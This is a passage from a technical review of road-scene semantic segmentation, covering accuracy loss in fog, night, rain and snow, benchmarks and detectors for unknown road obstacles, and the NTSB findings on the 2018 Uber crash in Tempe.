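Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, trained a network on Cityscapes and unlabelled ACDC images. In some training images, they replaced patches of road with road from elsewhere in the same image, and did the same for pavement, sky and five other background classes, so the surfaces varied but the labels stayed correct. Averaged over three training runs, mIoU on the ACDC validation images rose from 62.6% to 64.5%. When they took patches from a different class and changed the labels to match, mIoU instead fell to 60.5%. A network that depends less on a particular surface is therefore more accurate in bad weather, but the gain of two points is small compared with the total loss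 of accuracy.

Networks also use the surroundings to identify an object. In work cited by Leipnitz and colleagues, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested object detectors by pasting objects from one image into another. This affected the detection of both the pasted object and other objects in the scene.

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports on a challenge that included 329 Cityscapes images with random backgrounds in place of the road and pavement. SegFormer-B5 received a combined score for accuracy and confidence of 39.1 on these images and 51.5 on Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops. The winning model scored 71.0 and 73.9, so it depended much less on a normal street around the objects. The combined score doesn't show how much of SegFormer's loss came from wrong labels and how much from misplaced confidence.

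In Cityscapes the road is nearly always at the bottom of the image and the sky at the top, because the camera position never changes. Kamann and Rother tested how much networks depend on such regularities by applying barrel distortion, which bends the image outwards, and bending the labels to match. This left colours and weather unchanged. PSPNet lost 35 points and GSCNN 38, but DeepLabv3+ lost only 8, so dependence on the usual geometry varies greatly between designs. The distortion also changes the shape of objects, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shape from that of position.

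**Lost visual evidence.** At night or in fog, the camera records less of the scene, and training can't fully make up for that. Sakaridis and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+ on each ACDC condition separately, with about 400 images each, and tested every version on all four conditions:

| Test images | Cityscapes model | Fog model | Night model | Rain model | Snow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7% | 68.7% | 58.5% | 65.2% | 59.2% |
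| Night | 25.0% | 40.7% | 59.2% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| Rain | 50.0% | 63.5% | 55.6% | 73.5% | 69.3% |
| Snow | 42.0% | 59.1% | 49.6% | 63.5% | 70.5% |

Training on night images raised the night score by 34 points, so most of the loss came from a lack of night images in training. But the night model still scored 14 points lower at night than the rain model did in rain. Excluding trucks, on which the night model scored just 8.3%, would narrow the gap to about 12 points.

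Among the other classes, buildings, vegetation, signs and sky were harder to segment at night, when they are often unlit. Person IoU was lowest in fog, at 53.5%, compared with 78.2% in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that fog reduces the contrast of distant people, who already cover few pixels. Pavement IoU was lowest in snow, which covers both road and pavement.

The ACDC score also counts areas that annotators could label only by using the daytime image. A model given only the night image has to guess there, so part of the accuracy gap to Cityscapes may be unavoidable with an ordinary camera.

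Artificial weather is a poor guide to a model's accuracy in real weather. DeepLabv3+ scored 64.1% in Kamann and Rother's artificial fog but 45.7% in real fog, which was also photographed with a different camera. In snow, it scored 18.8% on artificial images and 42.0% on real ones. A developer who relied on the artificial images would have underestimated the loss of accuracy in fog and overestimated it in snow.

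Tuning a network for the benchmark can make it more fragile. When Kamann and Rother replaced one module of DeepLabv3+ with one that an automated search had optimised for clean images, the network did significantly worse on altered images. Generally, though, DeepLabv3+ variants that did better on clean images also did better on altered ones.

Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately make segmentation networks mislabel parts of a scene by placing printed patterns in it. Tests for weather and light don't cover this security problem.

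### The BRAVO challenge of 2024

The BRAVO challenge, which received nearly 100 submissions, tested both accuracy under changed conditions and the usefulness of the model's confidence. In the first track, participants could start from a pre-trained network but could use only Cityscapes as labelled training data for segmentation. In the second, they could also use BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas, IDD, WildDash 2 and two computer-generated datasets, GTA5 and SHIFT.

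The organisers tested all models on six sets of images:

- ACDC, with real fog, night, rain and snow;
- SegmentMeIfYouCan, with real photographs of objects that rarely appear on roads;
- 500 Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops on the lens;
- 308 Cityscapes images with artificial light flares;
- 656 Cityscapes images with artificially inserted unknown objects of 26 kinds;
- the 329 Cityscapes images with random backgrounds.

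BRAVO doesn't measure how much accuracy a Cityscapes model loses on Indian roads. Entrants could train on IDD, a dataset of Indian road scenes, but none of the six test sets focused on another country.

For the first part of the score, Vu and colleagues combined six measures on pixels of known classes. One is mIoU. Another is ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The other four measure how well the confidence separates correct from wrong labels. The second part combines three measures of how well low confidence marks unknown objects. Both parts, and the final index, use the harmonic mean, which for the two parts $S$ (semantic) and $O$ (unknown objects) is:

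$$\text{BRAVO} = \frac{2\,S\,O}{S + O}$$

The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of a model's scores on known classes and unknown objects, so a low score on either reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. One entry scored 66.3 on known classes and 22.5 on unknown objects. Its index was 33.6, whereas the ordinary average would be 44.4.

The winning team built a very simple model. In *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) describe how they took DINOv2, a vision model pre-trained on a very large image collection without human labels, and added a linear decoder. This is a single layer that computes the class scores of each image patch as a weighted sum of its features. They then trained the whole network on Cityscapes. These are some of their results, with mIoU and ECE averaged over every test set except SegmentMeIfYouCan:

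| Model | mIoU | ECE | Known classes | Unknown objects | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 large, linear decoder (winner) | 76.7% | 2.0% | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former decoder | 78.2% | 5.0% | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 |
| DINOv2 small, linear decoder | 66.5% | 2.5% | 69.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| DeiT III small, linear decoder | 44.9% | 1.7% | 62.8 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| SegFormer-B5 (organisers' baseline) | 67.4% | 30.7% | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |

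The winner beat the SegFormer baseline by 31 points on the index, but by only 9 points on mIoU. Most of its lead on the index came from better confidence values and better detection of unknown objects. The index is therefore a poor measure of how much more accurately the winner labels a street in the rain.

#### Pre-training and model size

The effect of pre-training is clearest in the two small models, DeiT III and DINOv2, which have the same size and decoder. DeiT III, which learned from a collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, reached 44.9% mIoU, while DINOv2 reached 66.5%. Because the models differ in both the method of pre-training and the number of images used, Kerssies and colleagues can't say how much of the 22-point difference is due to the number of images.

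Larger DINOv2 models were more accurate. With the linear decoder and the standard patch size, mIoU rose with each increase in model size, from 66.5% for the small model to 71.7%, 75.9% and 77.6% for the giant one. The BRAVO index, however, peaked at the second-largest model. The giant model was more accurate on known classes but worse at marking unknown objects.

#### The most accurate model was not the most reliable

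Mask2Former is a more elaborate decoder that predicts whole regions along with their classes. Combined with the giant DINOv2 model, it achieved the highest mIoU, 78.2%, but its confidence values were less useful. A threshold that accepts 95% of its correctly labelled pixels also accepts 64% of the wrong ones, compared with 38% for the linear decoder on the same DINOv2 model. For a vehicle that has to decide which labels to ignore, that difference probably matters more than Mask2Former's 0.6-point gain in mIoU.

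Mask2Former was nevertheless the best at marking unknown objects. Across all submissions, the scores for known classes and for unknown objects were practically uncorrelated (R = −0.05), so a manufacturer has to test both.

#### Why more datasets didn't help

Vu and colleagues were surprised that the second track, which allowed additional training datasets, produced no better results. Its winner reached 62.6, compared with 77.9 in the first track. The two winners used different networks, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But two other teams entered both tracks, and their best entries also scored slightly lower with the additional datasets: 60.8 instead of 61.2, and 58.8 instead of 61.1.

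This result is compatible with the HRNet experiment, in which training on Cityscapes and ACDC together closed most of the gap. The additional training images in that experiment came from the same camera and the same weather as the test images. BRAVO's additional datasets included bad weather too, but the images came from other cameras and places. The index also rewards good confidence values, which extra labelled images don't necessarily improve.

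### Adaptation with unlabelled images

Labelling foggy or dark images is slow and expensive, but recording them is cheap. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer therefore trains the model on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled images of the new conditions at the same time.

In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight early adaptation methods with DeepLabv2, and most did no better than the 38.0% the network achieved without adaptation. The best was FDA, which transfers the general colour and lighting of the new images to the training images. It reached 45.7%, slightly below the 47.1% achieved by training on 100 labelled ACDC images.

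Most current methods use two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher labels the unlabelled images, and the student learns from these labels as well as from the real ones in Cityscapes. After each step, the teacher's weights $\theta_T$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta_S$:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_T + 0.001\,\theta_S$$

The slow updates keep the teacher's labels stable. To limit the effect of wrong labels, the loss gives the teacher's labels less weight when its confidence is low. If the teacher's confidence exceeds a set threshold at 70% of the pixels in an image, each of its labels for that image counts 0.7 times as much as a human label.

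This safeguard fails when the teacher is confident but wrong. If the teacher regularly labels snow-covered pavement as road, the student learns the same mistake and passes it back. Li and colleagues try to break this cycle by directing their patch exchange at uncertain areas. They divide each image into 64 patches and score each patch's uncertainty as one minus the gap between the teacher's two highest class probabilities. A patch with 45% for pavement and 40% for road scores 0.95, which is very uncertain, while one with 90% and 5% scores 0.15. The researchers then overwrite the more uncertain half of each class's patches with pixels from the less uncertain half, and train the student to give the same answer as for the original image.

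Another approach is to clean up the image with a restoration network before or during segmentation. The restoration network may invent plausible details, which the segmentation network then labels with high confidence. *Ultra* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains both networks together and lets information pass between them only if it appears to help the other task.

Scores on the ACDC test images have risen considerably since 2021:

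| Method | Year | mIoU on ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 without adaptation | 2021 | 38.0% |
| FDA | 2021 | 45.7% |
| DAFormer | 2022 | 55.4% |
| HRDA | 2022 | 68.0% |
| MIC | 2023 | 70.4% |
| CoDA | 2024 | 72.6% |
| WA2Net | 2025 | 73.8% |
| Ultra | 2026 | 73.0% |
| ICM | 2026 | 75.7% |

The large gains came early, and the differences between methods since 2024 are small enough that some may be due to chance. Ultra's additions raised the score on the validation images from 65.0% to 65.6% with DAFormer as the base network. In Li and colleagues' repeated runs with the same framework, scores varied by about that much from one run to the next.

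ICM's lead also comes partly from its pre-trained model, DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Li and colleagues report that ICM scores 1.3 to 2 points higher than the same system without patch exchange, which implies that MIC with DINOv3 alone reaches about 74%. MIC had scored 70.4% with its original, older network, so the better pre-trained model contributed more than the new method. Neither ICM nor Ultra includes a comparison with SAM 3, the successor to SAM2.

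### What remains of the gap to clear weather

The size of the loss depends on which scores one compares. ViT-Adapter, a transformer model, scored 85.2% on Cityscapes but almost 7 points lower, 78.4%, on ACDC's bad-weather images, even after training on ACDC images labelled by people.

For adapted models, the clear images in ACDC provide a fairer comparison, because the camera and region are the same:

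| Method | Clear weather | Fog, night, rain and snow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRDA | 75.2% | 68.0% | 7.2 points |
| MIC | 77.0% | 70.4% | 6.6 points |
| CISS | 78.1% | 69.6% | 8.5 points |

ICM's score of 75.7% is about 11 points below the best Cityscapes score of 86.4%, but the gap also reflects a change of camera and a different model. Bad weather and darkness probably still lower a good adapted model's mIoU by about 7 to 10 points, compared with the 45 points that HRNet lost without adaptation in 2021.

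More than half of the mIoU difference between ICM and ViT-Adapter comes from two classes, sky and vegetation. ICM scores 77.4% on sky, compared with 96.4% for ViT-Adapter, and 78.1% on vegetation, compared with 90.2%. It nearly matches ViT-Adapter on people (77.2% compared with 79.0%) and is clearly better on riders. Confusing a dark sky with a tree rarely endangers anyone. ICM's road IoU of 90.2%, 6 points below ViT-Adapter's, is a more serious problem.

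Night remains the hardest condition. Li and colleagues attribute most of ICM's gains on ACDC to fog and snow. They suspect that it works less well in severe darkness, and they found the same weakness on Dark Zurich. After adaptation to Dark Zurich, *Ultra* scored 52.8% on that dataset's validation images and 59.3% on Nighttime Driving, a separate set of night images it had not seen during adaptation.

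All these methods require images of the conditions in advance. A manufacturer can record fog and snow, but not every combination of camera, country, season and weather. Without such images, performance depends largely on the pre-trained model and how developers use it. The winner of BRAVO performed well under several changes absent from its training data, while the SAM2-based model of Landgraf and colleagues performed poorly in synthetic rain.

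Models that accept class names as text are more flexible but still much less accurate. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) tests several of them after training on only seven Cityscapes classes. On ACDC, with all 19 classes, they scored between 37% and 45%. One model, SAN, scored 86.4% on road but 0.1% on riders.

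## What happens when an object belongs to no class the model knows?

A model adapted to fog and snow still has only the classes it learned. If a wooden pallet falls off a lorry or a deer steps onto the road, a model with the 19 Cityscapes classes has no correct label for it. It may label some of the pallet's pixels fence and others car. The most dangerous label is road, because the label map then shows a free lane where the pallet lies. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) cites the German Insurance Association, which counts collisions with unexpected obstacles among the major causes of traffic accidents.

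The model may label the object "road" with high confidence, because softmax only compares the known classes with one another. Confidence would be low only if several classes fitted about equally well, which need not be the case for an unknown object.

To find objects outside the model's classes, researchers add a detector that gives each pixel an anomaly score. A higher score means the pixel is more likely to belong to an unknown object, and pixels that score above a threshold are flagged. The standard Cityscapes test can't measure how well the detector works because it skips pixels labelled void, so researchers have built separate datasets.

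### Test sets for unknown objects

**Lost and Found** (2016) uses the same camera setup as Cityscapes and shows small obstacles on German streets. Its annotators labelled only the obstacles and the road. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues found labelling mistakes and point out that the dataset treats children and bicycles as unknown, although both appear in the Cityscapes training images. They removed the images with either problem, which left 1,043 of the 1,203 test images.

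The Static part of **Fishyscapes** consists of Cityscapes images with objects such as cows and sofas pasted in. Another part reuses images from Lost and Found, without the children and bicycles. Fishyscapes also labels the rest of each scene, so a false alarm on a building counts as an error. The test labels are secret.

**Road Anomaly** (2019) is a collection of 60 photographs of animals, rocks, debris and other unusual things on or near roads.

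**SegmentMeIfYouCan** (2021), which the BRAVO challenge drew on, has two tracks, also with secret labels. For AnomalyTrack, Chan and colleagues removed poor images from Road Anomaly and added 68 new ones, for a total of 100. These show 26 kinds of unknown object, which can be anywhere in the scene. ObstacleTrack scores only pixels on the road. Its 327 images show 31 kinds of obstacle, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, some of them at night or on snow. Chan and colleagues warn that a good result can't certify that a detector is fit for real roads.

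**ISSU** (2025) shows Indian roads and is the first real-world dataset of this kind with labels for both known and unknown classes. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues describe it in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*. It uses the 19 Cityscapes classes plus one for unknown objects on the road or within two metres of it, such as tyres, water tanks, animals, piles of sand and deep potholes. Because auto-rickshaws are so common in India, the annotators marked them as void, which excludes them from the score. ISSU has its own 3,436 training images, none of which contain unknown objects, so researchers can train a detector on either Cityscapes or ISSU and see how much the change of country matters. Besides the still images, ISSU has a test set of video frames from a cheaper dashboard camera.

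Laskar and colleagues list how much of each dataset consists of unknown objects:

| Test set | Labelled images | Share of pixels in unknown objects | Area scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,203 | 0.12% | Road |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | 2.10% | Whole scene |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | 0.23% | Whole scene |
| Road Anomaly | 60 | 9.85% | Whole scene |
| AnomalyTrack | 100 | 13.80% | Whole scene |
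| ObstacleTrack | 327 | 0.12% | Road |
| ISSU, still images | 980 | 2.18% | Whole scene or road |
| ISSU, video frames | 1,140 | 1.20% | Whole scene or road |

### Average precision, AUROC and FPR95

Three metrics measure how well the anomaly scores separate unknown objects from everything else, and none depends on a threshold the developer chooses.

Average precision (AP) combines precision, the share of flagged pixels that really belong to unknown objects, with recall, the share of unknown-object pixels that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold step by step raises recall and usually lowers precision. With $P_n$ and $R_n$ as precision and recall at step $n$:

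$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

A perfect detector reaches an AP of 100%, and random scores reach an AP equal to the share of non-void pixels that belong to unknown objects. That share is about 14% on AnomalyTrack and 2.4% on the ISSU still images, so the same AP is further above chance on ISSU.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pixel of an unknown object scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless pixel. Random scores give an AUROC of 50% on every dataset.

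FPR95 is the share of harmless pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown-object pixels, so a lower value is better.

An FPR95 of 5% sounds good. But take an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with an unknown object of 2,000 pixels, roughly the average size in Lost and Found:

| | Pixels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown object | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) |
| Everything else | 2,071,600 | about 104,000 (5%) |

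Under 2% of the flagged pixels belong to the object. The falsely flagged pixels would fill a square of about 320 by 320 pixels. The FPR95 would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flagged pixels to be correct.

AUROC barely reflects this problem. A detector that catches 95% of the object at a false positive rate of 5% has an AUROC of at least 90%, and possibly more than 99%. Scores this high also make methods hard to compare. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 98.7% on Fishyscapes Static, only 0.4 points more than the older method it builds on.

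On AnomalyTrack, where the unknown objects are much larger, an FPR95 of 5% would mean that about 76% of the flagged pixels are correct. A developer therefore needs both the FPR95 and the size of the objects to estimate how many false alarms a detector will raise.

All three measures count pixels, so large objects dominate them. In AnomalyTrack, unknown objects cover between 0.5% and 40% of an image, so the largest can count as much as 80 of the smallest. Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions. In one version of this test, an unknown object is found if its overlap with the flagged area exceeds 50%, and a flagged region is a false alarm if no more than half of it lies on unknown objects. The best method of 2021 had an AP of 85.5% on AnomalyTrack, but it found only 147 of the 262 unknown objects and raised 421 false alarms.

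### How the detectors work and where they break

#### Low confidence or a low maximum logit

The simplest detectors need only the output of the segmentation model. For a pixel with class probabilities $p_c$ and logits $z_c$, the anomaly score is one of these:

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = 1 - \max_c p_c \qquad\qquad s_{\text{logit}} = -\max_c z_c$$

Unlike softmax, the maximum logit retains information about whether the logits are high or low overall. A low maximum suggests that no class fits well.

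Softmax confidence reached an average precision of 28.0% on AnomalyTrack in 2021. It found 29 of the 262 objects and raised 714 false alarms. Monte Carlo dropout, which is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to what the model hasn't learned), reached 28.9%. Both methods miss unknown objects that the model classifies with high confidence, and raise false alarms at the borders between known classes, where confidence is normally low.

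Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, try to reduce such errors by judging groups of pixels together. They take features from InternImage, a large pre-trained convolutional network, and group each image's pixels into five clusters with similar features. If more than 30% of a cluster's pixels have a maximum logit below 1.5, they label the whole cluster unknown. On Road Anomaly, the method had an AP of 50.0% but an FPR95 of 61.6%. Nayal and colleagues suspect that known and unknown objects have similar features in complex scenes and end up in the same cluster.

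#### Training with pasted-in objects

In outlier exposure, developers cut objects out of general image collections, paste them into street scenes and train the model to give every class the same probability for those objects. With 19 classes, the ideal output for a pasted sofa is about 5% for each class. Developers hope the model will also give even probabilities for objects that were not in its training data.

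This method achieved the 85.5% on AnomalyTrack in 2021. It can also improve other detectors. Laskar and colleagues trained RbA (described below) on ISSU with and without pasted-in objects. With them, AP on the still images rose only from 75.7% to 79.1%, but FPR95 fell from 73.4% to 3.9%. The pasted-in objects mainly helped with the unknown objects that were hardest to detect. With PEBAL, another method, AP fell from 69.9% to 64.5% even though FPR95 improved.

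This approach is limited by the choice of objects, since no collection contains everything that could end up on a road. Pasted objects also differ from real ones in lighting and at their edges, and a network can learn to react to those differences. Nayal and colleagues add that the extra training can reduce accuracy on the known classes.

#### Rejection by all class masks

Mask2Former and similar region-based networks typically produce 100 masks, each with a class and a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it covers each pixel. If no mask with a known class covers a pixel, the pixel probably belongs to an unknown object.

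RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses this principle. Yan and Elger use a simple form of it, taken from an earlier method called Maskomaly. For pixel $x$, with $m_i(x)$ as the coverage by mask $i$ and $c_i$ as the highest class probability of that mask:

$$s(x) = \min_i \left(1 - m_i(x)\,c_i\right)$$

Only masks with a class probability above 0.7 count toward the anomaly score. Suppose the road mask has a class probability of 0.95. On clear asphalt its coverage is 0.98, so the anomaly score is 0.07. On a pallet its coverage might fall to 0.2, and if no other mask covers the pallet, the score rises to 0.81.

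Mask2Anomaly also combines class probabilities with mask coverage, but it uses a network modified to make outputs differ more clearly between known and unknown regions.

Because each mask covers a whole region, these methods tend to flag entire objects rather than scattered pixels. They miss an unknown object when the mask for a known class spreads over it. If the road mask covers the pallet with a value of 0.9, the pallet's anomaly score is only 0.15. In unfamiliar surroundings they make the opposite error and flag known classes as unknown, because the masks no longer cover those classes reliably.

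Yan and Elger add a check for gaps in the road mask. They fill in the outline of the road, cut out every area inside it that the mask left uncovered, and use CLIP to compare each cutout with text descriptions of the 19 known classes. If no description matches with a confidence above 0.8, the cutout counts as an unknown object. This needs no further training, and it had the highest AP in their comparison on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. However, the check relies on mask number 20 of their network, which they found by trial always shows the road. After retraining, the road might appear in a different mask, so developers would have to repeat the search.

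#### Comparison with a regenerated image

Another approach uses a generative network to turn the finished label map back into a photographic image, which a second network compares with the camera image. If the segmentation model labelled a dog as road, the generated image shows asphalt in its place, and the difference between the two images shows where the dog is.

The generated picture also differs from the original in harmless ways, such as the colour of a car or the pattern of a wall, so the method depends on the comparison network to ignore these differences. On AnomalyTrack, this method reached an AP of 52.3% in 2021. It found 109 of the 262 objects but raised 1,225 false alarms. Yan and Elger consider such methods less suitable for real-time use because generating an image takes a lot of computing power.

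JSR-Net, a related method, reconstructs only the road surface. After training on ISSU, it had an AP of 85.7% on the road but 4.2% on the whole scene, which is barely better than chance.

#### Distance in the features of a pre-trained model

These methods check whether a pixel's features resemble those in the training images, without using the final labels. An early version measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from a pixel's features to the average for a class, adjusted for how much features in that class normally vary. It reached only 20.0% average precision on AnomalyTrack with features from a network trained on Cityscapes. Chan and colleagues explain that such methods also react to unfamiliar scenes, such as those with new road surfaces.

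Features from large pre-trained models work much better. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same convolutional network, one pre-trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and the other with DINOv3. The ImageNet version averaged 51.9% AP across Road Anomaly and two Fishyscapes validation sets, while the DINOv3 version averaged 68.7%.

SAFe itself works in four steps:

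1. Two unchanged DINOv3 networks convert the image into feature vectors, each describing a small patch.
2. Density models, trained on Cityscapes, estimate how likely each vector $z$ is for every known class $y$. The overall likelihood is $p(z) = \sum_y p(z \mid y)\,P(y)$, where $P(y)$ is how common the class is. A low value gives a high anomaly score.
3. SAM 3 divides the image into segments, and the scores are averaged within each one.
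4. SAM 3 also searches for road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky by name. The score there drops to the lowest value in the image.

The last step removes many false alarms but can also erase a real obstacle if SAM 3 includes it in the road. This may have happened on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the step raised AP from 77.2% to 81.3% but worsened FPR95 from 6.7% to 11.0%. SAFe is also far too slow for a moving vehicle. It takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in that time.

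#### Road confidence and depth, without training

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses SAM 2 to find only the road. The method marks three points near the bottom of the image as road and two near the top as something else, and draws a box around the lower 70%. The anomaly score is high wherever SAM 2 has little confidence that a pixel is road. A second pre-trained model estimates depth, and the method discards any flagged region at the same depth as the surrounding road, since it is probably a manhole cover or a painted marking.

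The result depends heavily on the points and the box. On Lost and Found, AP was 4.5% with a single point, 24.5% with all five, and 71.1% with all five plus the box. The point positions assume a normal forward-facing camera, and an obstacle close to the car could lie under one of the points marked as road. The depth check can also discard flat debris.

In the benchmark's own evaluation, the method scored 71.5% on Lost and Found and 51.3% on ObstacleTrack. It scored 14.6% on AnomalyTrack, about the same as random guessing. Varghese and colleagues explain that they designed it only for obstacles on the road.

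### Do high scores carry over to harder scenes?

The best methods score close to the maximum on SegmentMeIfYouCan. In the comparison that Delić and colleagues published in September 2026, UNO leads on AnomalyTrack with an AP of 96.3%, and SAFe leads on ObstacleTrack with 95.5%. UNO is a mask-based method with an extra class for unknown objects, trained on examples pasted into the training images.

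The table compares AP and FPR95 on two small test sets with results on the ISSU still images. The Road Anomaly results for RbA and Mask2Anomaly come from Nayal and colleagues, and the rest come from Delić and colleagues and Laskar and colleagues. PixOOD, like SAFe, uses features from a pre-trained model.

| Method (AP / FPR95) | Road Anomaly, 60 images | AnomalyTrack, 100 images | ISSU, trained on Cityscapes | ISSU, trained on ISSU |
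|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 88.5% / 7.4% | 96.3% / 2.0% | 55.5% / 92.9% | 71.4% / 3.0% |
| RbA | 90.3% / 4.9% | 94.5% / 4.6% | 56.4% / 80.7% | 79.1% / 3.9% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 79.7% / 13.5% | – | 37.5% / 79.8% | 32.0% / 66.9% |
| PixOOD | 66.4% / 27.9% | 68.9% / 54.3% | 11.4% / 73.7% | 20.3% / 39.4% |
| SAFe | 93.7% / 5.8% | 95.9% / 4.1% | 32.1% / 16.9% | 58.8% / 17.7% |

The high scores on AnomalyTrack drop on the Indian roads in ISSU. Part of the fall in AP is due to the smaller share of unknown-object pixels in ISSU, but this doesn't affect FPR95, the share of harmless pixels a model flags when it catches 95% of the unknown-object pixels. UNO's FPR95 rises from 2% on AnomalyTrack to 93% on ISSU. After training on ISSU, it is 3%, so most of the loss comes from the unfamiliar surroundings rather than from unusually difficult objects.

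UNO is still somewhat useful on unfamiliar roads. With a threshold that flags 5% of harmless pixels, it catches 79% of unknown-object pixels. The enormous number of false alarms comes from trying to catch most of the rest.

Delić and colleagues chose between versions of SAFe using images from two small test sets, Road Anomaly and Fishyscapes validation, so its 93.7% on Road Anomaly isn't an independent result.

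On the road surface alone, the picture is quite different:

| Method (AP / FPR95) | ObstacleTrack | ISSU, road only, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 93.2% / 0.2% | 66.3% / 90.8% |
| RbA | 95.1% / 0.1% | 76.1% / 68.9% |
| PixOOD | 88.9% / 0.3% | 92.3% / 5.1% |
| SAFe | 95.5% / 0.04% | 93.8% / 1.7% |

Here the two methods based on pre-trained features keep their high AP, while the mask-based methods lose a lot. Road surfaces look fairly similar everywhere, but the shops, traffic and clutter beside an Indian road have little in common with what is beside a German one. A detector limited to the road is therefore the most promising option for a vehicle in unfamiliar places, though it first needs a reliable way to find the road area, which the benchmarks take from human labels.

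Cheap cameras, darkness and small objects remain difficult even after training on Indian roads. UNO's FPR95 rose from 3.0% to 89.7% on the dashcam frames. On the still images, RbA's FPR95 rose from 3.4% by day to 74.4% in poor light and bad weather, although its AP fell only from 79.6% to 75.4%. EAM, another mask-based method, had a region-level F1 score (which combines missed objects and false alarms) of 73.7% for large objects but 17.2% for the smallest, which are roughly 7 to 16 pixels across.

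False alarms also remove the labels of known objects. If the detector flags a car as unknown, the planner loses the information that it is a car. Laskar and colleagues measure this with open IoU, which is calculated like mIoU but also counts as errors the known-object pixels flagged as unknown and the unknown-object pixels given a known label. UNO, trained on Cityscapes, had an ordinary mIoU of 68.1% on the ISSU still images. Its open IoU was 12.0% when the threshold was set to catch 95% of the unknown-object pixels. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless pixels, open IoU was 65.6%, but the detector missed about a fifth of the unknown-object pixels.

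## What do crashes and recalls show about perception on real roads?

When a model mislabels part of a road scene, the error does harm only if the vehicle acts on it. Another sensor may correct it, or the mislabelled area may lie far from the planned path. A vehicle can also detect an obstacle correctly and still hit it. A crash is a failure of the whole vehicle, so an error in one perception model may explain all, part or none of it.

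Two US agencies publish detailed evidence on such failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines their probable causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, investigates possible defects and publishes companies' recall reports. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall is often just a software update that the company has already installed.

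### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. In NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators used the vehicle's records to reconstruct how its software classified her:

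| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
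| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar detected her when the car was still more than 100 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed her class, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. It then used a default for the new class, treating an object classed as "other" as stationary, while it could assume that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane.

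Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could build up by only 5 m/s² per second. Under those limits, a stop from 45 mph (72 km/h) takes about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. With that distance left, the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

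The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's known limits, including its inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

The crash is weak evidence about camera segmentation, because the classes in the table came from radar and lidar, and the woman becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact. But it does show that an object's label can flip back and forth, a weakness the usual segmentation scores don't measure. Cityscapes and CamVid results count wrong pixels image by image, so flipping lowers a model's score no more than being wrong equally often in a single stretch, even though flipping can be worse for software that predicts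 movement.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

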